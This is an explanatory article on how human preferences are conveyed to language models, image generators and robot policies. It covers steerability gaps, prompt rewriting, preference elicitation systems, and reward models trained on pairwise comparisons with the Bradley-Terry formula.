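# Conveying human preferences to text generators, image generators and robots

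## Text models, image models and robot policies, and what it means to prefer one output

Generative models are programs that produce new text, pictures or movements after training on large collections of existing ones. People who use them usually want something in particular. In this field, a *preference* is a person's ranking of the possible outputs, whether stated, shown through choices, or never put into words. Conveying that ranking is a problem for text generators, image generators and robots alike. For example, someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale and wants two sentences rather than an essay. Someone else asks an image generator for a piano recital poster with the pianist's hands on the keys. A third person tells a kitchen robot to put the mug on the table and wants it to pick the mug up by the handle.

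### How each kind of model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end, so the length of the answer depends on when it draws that token.

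Write x for the input and y for the whole output, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues write in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024):

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here π is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. For a text model of this kind, it is easy to compute the probability of any answer, even one that a person wrote.

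Most image generators work differently. A *diffusion* or *flow* model starts from random noise covering the whole canvas and cleans it up in small steps. To train one, developers take a picture y with its caption x, draw a sheet of noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

$$y^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\, y$$

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at τ = 1 it is the picture. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the caption, and predicts y − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called rectified flow, alongside the older diffusion method, which adds noise in many small steps and trains the network to predict the noise. Some text models use a similar idea, starting from a page of masked tokens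 and filling in many positions at once.

To make a new picture, the software starts from fresh noise, computes the direction, moves a short way along it, and repeats. A single long step would produce a blur, because many training pictures are compatible with the same noise, and a network that minimises squared error outputs the average of the directions to all of them. After a short step, fewer pictures remain plausible and the average becomes sharper. The last steps settle details such as the pianist's knuckles. Different starting noise gives a different poster for the same caption, and some posters come up more often than others, so a flow model is also a policy π(y|x). However, the probability of a given poster is hard to compute.

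Current robot policies, called *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), combine the two designs. Developers take a language model that also accepts images and add a part that outputs movements. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. The network receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the angles of the robot's joints. In ten flow steps, it turns random noise into a *chunk* of 50 consecutive motor commands. At the model's top rate of 50 commands a second, one chunk lasts one second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the mug is on the table.

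VLAs have since been tested in factories. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot running the model took metal brackets from bins and placed them in trays in the order needed for each car. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

The cycle of looking and moving sets robots apart from image generators, because what the cameras see next depends on what the arm has just done. The output y is therefore a whole *trajectory*, the record of one attempt from start to end. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, write its probability with oₜ for what the robot observes at step t and aₜ for what it does:

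$$P(y) = p(o_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Training can change only the factor π. The other factors, the starting scene and physics, make errors compound. If a grasp is a centimetre off, the gripper ends up somewhere the training data rarely covered, and the next movement is likely to be worse.

### A number for what the user wants

Let U(y), the *utility*, be a number for how well output y suits a particular user on a particular request. If the user prefers one poster to another, the preferred poster has the higher U. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) give every user and use case a separate utility function, since somebody who wants clip art for a slide today may want a photograph tomorrow. They add that such goals are often latent or hard to articulate. The developer does not know U, and the user often could not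 write it down but would recognise the right poster on sight. The *steerability gap* is their term for the difference in U between the best output a model can produce and the one the user ends up with.

U is an idealisation. Somebody who likes poster A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A has no U, because no three numbers fit that pattern. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true function might not exist where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste. The notation is still useful because it separates what a model tends to produce (π) from what a person would like it to produce (U).

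### Why imitation falls short

Developers build π in stages. In *pretraining*, a text model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), developers often use trillions of tokens, and recent production systems are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the network, also called a weight). Robot data are scarcer, and Black and colleagues had about 10,000 hours.

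*Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. For a chatbot the set consists of instructions paired with example answers, which, as *Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, show what a good response looks like. The quantity to minimise has the same form as before:

$$L = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Only the data change. Black and colleagues explain why a robot needs both stages. Polished demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a policy trained only on them would never learn to recover from mistakes. The messier pretraining data, on the other hand, do not teach it to work efficiently.

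The later stages of training vary from model to model. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces these stages for several open models. OLMo 2 is fine-tuned on examples, then trained on preference pairs (two outputs for the same input, with a label for the better one), and then trained with reinforcement learning against automatic checks. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes before the preference pairs, and one version of OLMo 3 skips fine-tuning on examples.

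Training on good examples is not enough because imitation does not optimize for U. With enough data and a large enough network, L reaches its minimum when π(y|x) equals the frequency with which y follows x in the data. If one in twenty example answers to questions like the one about bread is two sentences long, a perfect imitator gives a two-sentence answer one time in twenty. More data of the same kind will not help a user who wants a short answer, since the model already matches the data. The model also uses the same π for a second user who wants the full chemistry of starch.

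*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) pointed out that the pretraining objective, predicting the next token of a web page, is different from following a user's instructions. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this an *objective mismatch* and considers the obvious remedy of training directly on the user's objective. For many tasks that is impossible, because nobody can express the objective as something to optimise. Fine-tuning on better examples narrows the mismatch, but the model then learns to produce the typical answer of the people who wrote the examples rather than the typical web page.

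Under the same instruction, some demonstrators grip the mug by the handle and others by the rim. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn in *π0.7* that a policy trained naively on such mixed data averages the strategies, and a grip halfway between handle and rim may not hold the mug. A flow model can in principle keep the two grips apart, as separate peaks of π, but random noise then selects the grip and the user cannot choose it. As a remedy, Ai and colleagues label the training episodes with *how* the robot did the task as well as what it did. The labels include its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether it made a mistake. A person can then ask for a fast run without mistakes, because the model has learned which behavior goes with each label.

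### Three things people call a preference

Some preferences are standards that nearly everyone holds. A pianist in an image should have five fingers on each hand, an answer about bread should be true, and a mug carried by a robot should arrive in one piece. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* counts truthfulness among a user's *implicit* intentions, since users expect it without asking for it. Other preferences are individual tastes, which differ between people but last from one request to the next, such as a reader's liking for short answers. A third kind is the intent behind a single request, which may never recur. For example, someone may want a robot to pick up a particular mug by its handle because the coffee in it is hot.

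Shared standards, personal taste and intent call for different evidence. Almost anyone can judge a shared standard, such as whether a hand has too many fingers, so a developer can pool the judgements of thousands of people. Evidence of taste has to come from the person concerned, or from people who resemble them. Intent has to come with the request, since no earlier data contain it. If most raters like long answers and a developer mistakes that taste for a shared standard, the model will give long answers to readers who wanted two sentences.

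For robots, *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the preference from the goal of the task. The instruction "Put the mug on the table" specifies where the mug should end up, and a preference narrows down how the robot should put it there. The paper's examples include keeping the path clear of part of the table, placing the mug with its handle facing outward and, for a user who likes to protect table surfaces, putting a coaster under it. A robot can ignore these preferences and still complete the task, so a test that counts only completed tasks would miss the failure.

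Taste and intent are harder to separate. A left-handed person may want the handle on the left every morning, while someone else may want it there only today because a stack of plates blocks the other side. The robot should make the same movement for both, but only the left-hander's preference is worth storing.

### The channels

Everything a model gets to work with about U comes from something that people do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every such act as a choice c from a set of options C. The set may be explicit (two posters side by side) or implicit (all the ways in which someone could have moved the mug). Each option corresponds to a behaviour ψ(c), and the person picks it with probability

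$$P(c \mid U) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, U(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, U(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

A large β describes someone who nearly always picks the best option, and β = 0 describes someone who picks at random. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula then gives a revised estimate of U from the person's choice.

What a choice reveals about a person's preferences depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A person who chooses between two paths that both reach the goal shows whether they mind the robot going over the rug, but nothing about the goal. A person who demonstrates a path shows both, because the paths they passed over include ones that miss the goal. However, a demonstration leaves the alternatives implicit, so the robot has to guess them. Someone steering a robot arm by remote control may have been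 unable to make the graceful movement that the formula treats as rejected.

In practice preferences travel through five channels.

| Channel | Example | When it acts | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer in two sentences" | With the request, or during a robot's run | No |
| Choice | Picking one of four posters | After the model has produced candidates | Only if a developer later trains on it |
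| Correction | "Shorter, please"; pushing the arm towards the handle | During or after an attempt | Only if a developer later trains on it |
| Demonstration | A sample answer in the prompt; guiding the arm through the grasp | Before an attempt | No in a prompt, yes in fine-tuning |
| Training data | Thousands of written examples or preference pairs | Before people use the resulting model | Yes |

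An instruction changes the input x but not the policy. It takes little effort and lasts only for the conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page advertises that users can redirect a robot in the middle of a task without technical language. But Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe in words. Their model therefore also accepts pictures of the state the robot should reach next.

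People can choose an output without using words, but they can't choose one that is not among the candidates. Each choice also produces a preference pair, which developers can use to train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers on human feedback and found pairwise comparison so common that people often treat it as the only kind of feedback. They consider it a very limited way for a person to communicate.

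People's corrections can help a robot in the moment and later serve as training data. Amin and colleagues have experts take over a robot by remote control when it errs, then use the recordings in the next round of training. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 aloud, step by step, through tasks such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Such sessions can then be used to fine-tune a second policy that gives the step-by-step instructions in the person's place.

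Demonstration requires more of the user, who has to be able to do the task. Most people can show a robot arm how to pick up a mug by the handle, but few can paint the recital poster. A policy that only imitates is also at best as good as its demonstrations, as Amin and colleagues point out.

Training data have the widest effect because changing a model's weights affects every later request and, unless the developer keeps separate copies, every user. Developers who train on preferences usually add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from drifting away from its earlier version, but it doesn't limit the change to one user. If a developer fine-tuned a shared chatbot for the reader who wanted two sentences about bread, everyone else's answers would get shorter too.

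## Prompting, answering questions and picking between outputs

Most people who use a chatbot or an image generator cannot retrain it, but they can reword the prompt, answer questions about what they want, or pick from several outputs. None of this changes the model's weights. How much of what a model can do is available to users through these methods?

### Two reasons for a disappointing output

Suppose the recital poster comes out badly. The model may be unable to draw hands on piano keys, or it may be able to and the user has not found a prompt that gets it to do so. Vafa and colleagues separate these two causes. Let Y be the set of all possible outputs, S the set of outputs the model can produce, and ŷ the output the user ends up with. Then

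$$\max_{y \in Y} U(y) - U(\hat{y}) = \underbrace{\max_{y \in Y} U(y) - \max_{y \in S} U(y)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{y \in S} U(y) - U(\hat{y})}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the user would rate the ideal poster 10 and the best poster the model can make 9, but ends up with one they rate 5. The five-point shortfall consists of a producibility gap of one and a steerability gap of four. If a new model can make the ideal poster but the user's prompts still lead to a 5, the producibility gap falls to zero, the steerability gap grows to five, and the user is no better off. A model that can draw only one poster has no steerability gap, but hardly anyone would want it.

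A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking it "can produce" any text, and its producibility gap is always zero. The formula is only useful if S means the outputs that turn up reasonably often for some prompt.

### Copying a picture the model has already made

Researchers can measure how well people steer an image generator by giving them a target image and seeing how closely they reproduce it. In a December 2023 experiment reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 participants each tried to reproduce one of 15 target images with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, two image generators from OpenAI. A poor copy is hard to interpret because the model may have been unable to make the target.

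Vafa and colleagues removed this ambiguity by taking each target y* from the same model that the participant would use. They told participants to get as close to the target as possible, so a picture y has the known utility U(y) = −d(y*, y), where d is the distance between two pictures as other people judge it. No picture has higher utility than the target, and the model has already produced the target, so the producibility gap is zero. The steerability gap is d(y*, ŷ), the distance between the target and the participant's copy ŷ.

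Researchers made each target image by prompting a model with a random caption from a collection of image descriptions. A participant then saw the image and had five tries at writing a prompt to reproduce it, seeing the result after each one. The study covered ten models released between 2022 and 2024, including both DALL-E models and several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux. The 277 participants made 2,770 copies of 554 targets, and separate raters judged the copies.

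The raters said that if they had wanted the target, they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the copies. They would have been very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. Further attempts helped only modestly. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74% for Photon-flash.

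The raters' other judgements suggest that the models were partly at fault, not just the participants' prompts. Raters saw a prompt next to both the target and the copy and chose the image it described better. If the models followed prompts faithfully, raters should nearly always have chosen the copy, but they chose the target for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

To measure how much participants learned from seeing their results, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's first prompt and asked for variations, without showing it the target or any of the images. They scored the resulting pictures with DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity as people do. When GPT-4o had as many rewrites as the participant, its best one achieved 52% of the participant's improvement. The best of 20 rewrites achieved 87%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent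 learning is the benefit of having several tries.

This conclusion is probably a little too strong, because GPT-4o was told to write *more detailed* variations, and adding detail is itself a sensible tactic. Some of the 52% may therefore be prompting skill rather than luck. Still, a participant who can see both the target and the latest attempt ought to beat a program with access to neither by a wider margin.

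Random noise also affects the results, since participants did not start from the noise that had produced the target. In a follow-up, participants could choose the *seed*, the number that fixes the starting noise, but the average similarity barely changed (0.674 against 0.672). Restricting one version of Stable Diffusion to a single seed made it easier to steer but reduced the range of pictures it could make.

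The 60% figure does not measure how often people fail in everyday use. Participants had to copy one exact picture, which is harder than getting a usable recital poster, since many different posters would do. But they had the target in front of them, which made their task easier, while most people start with a vague idea.

### The same test with headlines

A smaller study applied the method to five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Vafa and colleagues had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style, then asked 62 participants to get the same model to reproduce 118 of these rewrites. Participants saw the original headline and the target rewrite, and again had five attempts. They could not use words that appeared only in the target, since otherwise they could have dictated it.

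Raters were very satisfied with the results 17% of the time. The last headline was better than the first about half the time, as expected by chance. One target was a headline about the actor James Gandolfini's son, rewritten to resemble the title of an academic article. A participant asked for the style of a scientific article and got quite close on the first attempt. They then kept adding instructions (more artsy, more like a journal, less fancy), and by the fifth attempt the headline read like one for a profile in the arts pages.

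The headline study is weaker evidence than the image study because participants couldn't use the target's words, and supplying the phrase they want is the most useful thing a writer can do with a chatbot. The study still measures how well people can convey tone and style indirectly, which they did badly with these models.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent measurements are less direct, but they suggest that wording still matters a great deal. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of difficult tests for image generators, includes an experiment in which only the prompts change. Under the strict scoring rule, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 with the original prompts and 33.0 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller program built for rewriting prompts, made almost no difference.

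So more than half of the increase in score came from outputs that the image model could produce but didn't produce from the original wording. But the experiment had no human users, and the tests include problems where the picture depends on a calculation or on symbols. GPT-5.6 Sol may have solved some of these problems and then prompted the image model to draw the answers, which would help the user but has little to do with taste.

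Many users already have their prompts rewritten without asking for it. In 2023, DALL-E 3's programming interface sent prompts to GPT-4 by default, and GPT-4 typically added detail before the image model received them. A rewriter can fix poor phrasing, but it has to guess whatever the user left out. If a prompt for a poster doesn't specify a mood, the rewriter will add details that fit the mood it predicts.

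People using a more recent image model still run into this problem. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), participants created and edited textures with Google's Nano Banana. They praised the control it gave them when they could say clearly what they wanted, such as which part of an object should have which texture. But they repeatedly said the main difficulty was putting their wishes into words, and they found it hard to imagine a result before seeing it.

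For language models, *GenCtrl* treats dialogue as a control problem. It estimates from samples which outputs a user can reach, and gives a mathematical bound on the error of that estimate. The results vary widely even on trivial requests. According to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, the small model Gemma3-4B was nearly perfect at giving an even or an odd number on request, while SmolLM3-3B failed completely. Any language model can print both kinds of number, so the failure was that the request did not control which kind SmolLM3-3B printed.

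Text generators may also offer controls other than words. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) notes that people without training often struggle to convey their preferences in prompts. It instead uses *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the numbers inside the network while it writes, and the user sets how strongly. Fourteen people tried three chatbots with such controls, enough to show that the idea works in a conversation but too few to estimate how much a typical user would gain.

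### Picking a picture instead of describing it

If users struggle to describe what they want, they can choose between outputs instead. Vafa and colleagues tested a method they call *image steering*, in which the user writes one prompt and gets one picture. The software then shows two variations, and the user picks one or keeps the current picture. The session ends after four such rounds, and the user never edits the prompt.

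The variations come from changing the starting noise. If z is the noise behind the current picture and ε is a fresh sheet of noise, the software computes

$$z' = \frac{(1-s)\,z + s\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2 + s^2}}$$

and generates a picture from z′ with the same prompt. The number s sets the size of the change. At s = 0.1 the new picture stays close to the old one, and at s = 1 it starts from entirely new noise. The denominator keeps the spread of the noise at the level the model expects.

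The choice of s matters because the user can't choose between two suggestions that are nearly identical, while changes that are too large lose earlier progress. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a suitable s for each round. A simulated user had a hidden target and always picked the picture that DreamSim scored as closest to it. Over 60,000 simulated sessions, the software tried ten sizes of change in each round, recorded how much each improved the final picture, and increasingly chose the sizes that had worked. The image model did not change. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, calls this approach Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering.

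Vafa and colleagues then recruited 500 people to compare the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Some targets were varied pictures, and others were abstract tile patterns, chosen because they are hard to describe.

| Targets | Method | Average gain in DreamSim similarity | Last picture closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied pictures | Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% |
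| Varied pictures | Picking, untrained suggestions | 0.040 | 62.0% |
| Varied pictures | Picking, trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74.2% |
| Tile patterns | Rewriting the prompt | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Tile patterns | Picking, untrained suggestions | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Tile patterns | Picking, trained suggestions | 0.072 | 70.7% |

With trained suggestions, picking improved the picture more than twice as much as rewriting did. The advantage is real, but the ratio could be quite a bit smaller or larger, because the gain of 0.025 from rewriting has a standard error of 0.010. DreamSim was also used both to train the suggestions and to score the results, which somewhat favours the trained version. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, so rewriting may do better on current models that follow text more closely.

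### Asking the user questions

Varying the noise produces random differences between pictures, and the user may not care about any of them. A system could instead work out which decisions are still open and ask the user about them. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their example is a hiker who wants an icon for her club's app and types only "an app icon for hiking".

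A language model first turns the prompt into a list of features and values, such as "subject: hiking". It then proposes features that the prompt leaves open and a few possible values for each. To estimate what the user might want, it also writes several complete descriptions of icons that fit the list so far. If half of these descriptions include a mountain, the system takes the probability that the user wants one to be about one half.

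Each possible question q concerns one feature v with options s₁ to sₘ. Its score is

$$\text{score}(q) = -\,\alpha_v \sum_{i=1}^{m} p(s_i \mid v, R)\,\log p(s_i \mid v, R)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the system is sure of the answer and highest when all options are equally likely. The weight α reflects how much the feature affects whether the picture suits the user. Some invented numbers show how the two interact, with entropy in bits (logarithms to base 2):

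| Open feature | Estimated probabilities | Entropy | Weight α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | Mountain, backpack, boots or trail, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Style | Drawing 90%, photograph 10% | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Border | Four widths, 25% each | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The system asks about the main object. Style matters slightly more but is already nearly certain, and the border's width is uncertain but unimportant.

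To ask the question, the system generates one picture for each option, using the same noise and changing only the part of the prompt that concerns the main object. The hiker clicks on the mountain, or chooses "Other" and types something else. The system adds her answer to the list, which she can see and edit, and works out the next question. When she asks for an image, the language model first writes guidelines for prompting this image generator and then turns the list into a prompt.

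Wen and colleagues tested the formula on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing the user, and compared the final pictures with reference pictures. On one similarity measure, the original prompts scored 0.471, automatic rewriting without questions scored 0.513, letting a language model ask any questions scored 0.596, and choosing the questions by the formula scored 0.613. Most of the gain came from asking questions at all. For business cards, the formula did worse than free questioning, perhaps because a business card leaves few decisions open.

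In the test with people, 128 participants each came up with an idea for a logo, a poster, a room or one of five other kinds of design. Half wrote and revised prompts by hand and half used the question system, with up to 15 minutes each. Participants then rated how well the system had helped them get what they had in mind. The total rating averaged 21.84 out of 28 with questions, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without. People who answered questions also generated fewer images before they were satisfied, 4.88 on average against 8.06, and did not report a significantly higher workload.

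Among those who wrote prompts by hand, people who used image generators at least weekly gave higher ratings (19.73) than people who used them less often (17.56). With the question system, the two groups gave almost the same ratings (21.80 and 21.86). The questions may replace the skill of prompting, but the groups were too small to establish this.

All these ratings come from the people who made the pictures. They may have rated the system higher because it seemed attentive, and no outside judge could compare a finished picture with what its maker had imagined. Participants marked only 53% of the questions as useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

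The options also depend on what a language model predicts people usually want. Participants chose "Other" in under 5% of their answers. The options may have covered nearly everything, but Wen and colleagues point out that typing an answer takes more effort than clicking, so some people may have settled for a picture that was close enough.

### Learning over several rounds of choices

In the hiking example, the user answers one question at a time, each about a single feature. PASTA, the system presented in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025), infers the user's type from a series of their choices, without explicit questions.

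A user types a prompt of up to 12 words. In each of five rounds, PASTA shows 16 pictures in four columns. Each column comes from a different expanded version of the prompt, and the user does not see these versions. The user picks the column with the best picture and may add a short comment.

Between rounds, a language model reads the history h of the session and writes 25 new expansions in five categories. Some categories are general, such as adding detail, and others depend on the prompt, such as different breeds for a picture of a dog. A second, trained model gives each expansion p a value f(h, p), its estimate of how satisfied the user will be at the *end* of the session if PASTA shows that expansion now. The value of a set P of four expansions is their average:

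$$q(h, P) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{p \in P} f(h, p)$$

PASTA can therefore sort the expansions by value and take the best four, with at most one from each category. Because the value concerns the final result, an expansion that the user is unlikely to pick can still be among the four if it reveals something about the user's taste.

To train f, Nabati and colleagues collected more than 7,000 sessions from about 100 paid raters and simulated over 30,000 more. For the simulation, they assumed that users fall into a fixed number of types, each of which scores pictures differently. Nobody labelled the types in advance, so the training procedure alternates between estimating how likely each type is, given the choices in the data, and adjusting each type's scores to fit those choices better. Performance stopped improving at around 16 types, some of which clearly favoured certain subjects, such as animals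 or food. The model of users predicted about 70% of the raters' choices among the four columns.

When raters judged whether each round improved on the last, PASTA did better than an untrained version of the language model. It did best when trained on real and simulated sessions together, but slightly worse than the untrained version when trained on simulated sessions alone. So simulated users were a useful supplement to real ones but could not replace them. Nabati and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the versions at different times, possibly with different raters, which could have skewed this comparison.

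A second test largely avoids that problem, because raters saw the final pictures from both systems side by side. PASTA achieved an 85% relative improvement over the untrained model (which is not the same as winning 85% of the comparisons). The improvement shrank to 20% with Flux.1, an image model PASTA had not trained with. So some of what PASTA learned must have been about how Stable Diffusion XL, the original image model, responds to prompts, rather than about people.

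PASTA starts each session without knowing the user's type. A system that stored a user's preferences between sessions could skip some of the early rounds, but it might mistake a one-time request for a lasting preference.

### What people recognise but cannot describe

The qualities that users struggle to name are mostly visual ones, such as textures, the geometry of a pattern, lighting, and how colours and materials go together. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study began with a 21-word prompt for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and plenty of natural light. After six images, the prompt had grown to 160 words. The participant had readily chosen the added details from pictures, including a pale stone surround for the fireplace, pastel murals next to bright pop art, and strips of light under the bed.

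When people can describe what they want, words work better than choices, because each choice carries little information. Four rounds of choosing among two suggestions and the current picture allow at most 3⁴ = 81 sequences of choices. Five rounds with PASTA's four columns allow 4⁵ = 1,024. Two words from a vocabulary of a thousand allow a million combinations. All three systems therefore start with a written prompt and use choices to settle what the prompt left open.

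The choices may not always reveal a preference that the person already had. One participant told Wen and colleagues that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". The participant may have cared about lighting all along without noticing, or the four pictures on the screen may have created the preference, in which case four different pictures might have created a different one. Wen and colleagues concede that their formula assumes the preference already existed, and suggest that people who want to explore rather than reach a goal may need a different kind of system.

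## Turning people's comparisons into a score

A reward model trained on enough preference pairs can score outputs that nobody has compared. Given a request x and an output y, it computes a number r(x, y), an estimate of the utility U.

### Why people compare instead of grading

Scores that people give directly are hard to compare, because one rater's 7 is another's 5, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used seven experiments, each with 100 online workers, to test whether comparisons avoid this problem. Some workers entered a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number. The researchers converted the first group's numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups.

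| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven experiments. Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so "error" there means how often people disagreed. Comparing improved accuracy least for taglines, the task most like judging a poster.

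However, each comparison contains little information. A label with two possible values contains at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable. For example, if 90% of people would choose poster A over poster B, learning which one another person chose yields 0.47 bits on average. The label also doesn't record how strongly the person preferred their choice, or why.

Labels are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

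This inconsistency limits how well any score can predict choices. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time. Two independent choices then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. So even a model that always picked each person's usual favourite would predict only about 80% of these choices. The sample is small, but a reward model's accuracy should not be judged against 100%.

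### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that someone prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a large lead for one option gives that option a probability close to 100%. This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options and β set to 1.

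Training works backwards from choices to scores. For each preference pair, with y₊ for the preferred output and y₋ for the other, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives a two-sentence answer about bread a score of 1.2 and an essay a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers the short answer is σ(1) = 0.73. If the reader does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the reader prefers the essay, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31.

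Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which usually raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's. The strength of this push is one minus the probability the network gave to the reader's choice. In the example, it is 0.27 if the reader chose the short answer and 0.73 if they chose the essay, so less expected choices change the scores more. If 73 out of 100 readers prefer the short answer, the opposing pushes balance when its score is about 1 higher than the essay's.

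The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two outputs being compared, so adding 10 to the score of every answer about bread would leave it unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero, and an answer about bread and a recital poster that both score 1.2 need not be equally good.

### Building a reward model

To score text, developers usually start from a language model, which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h, before it predicts the next token. They feed in the request and a complete answer, and compute a single score, r = w·h + b, instead of predicting a token. They then train w and b, usually along with many of the network's other weights, on preference pairs. Image reward models often use the same design with a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text.

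| Dataset | Year | Outputs | Preference pairs | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 2023 | Images | 137,000 | Annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | 2023 | Images | 584,000 | Users of an image generator |
| HPDv2 | 2023 | Images | 798,000 | Annotators |
| MHP | 2024 | Images | 918,000 | Annotators |
| HPDv3 | 2025 | Images | 1.17 million | Annotators and Midjourney users |
| SynPref-40M | 2025 | Text | 40 million | Mostly language models |

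The last row is so large because people did little of the labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked them in two stages. In the first, human annotators verified labels using search engines and other tools. The researchers tested a reward model trained on the data so far against these labels, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. Language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and reward models filtered and relabelled the rest without human help. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

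One of the largest resulting models, which have 8 billion parameters, picked the better answer 93.7% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, but only 70.6% of the time on a test made from real people's choices. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on other tests.

For images, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) relied much more on people in *HPSv3*. Annotators first had to match the majority choice of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair. Apart from Midjourney users' choices, which they used as they were, the researchers trained their reward model, HPSv3, only on pairs with more than 95% confidence in the result. This filter removes careless labels but also the pairs on which tastes differ most.

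HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score instead of a single number, which makes training less sensitive to doubtful labels. This raised accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%.

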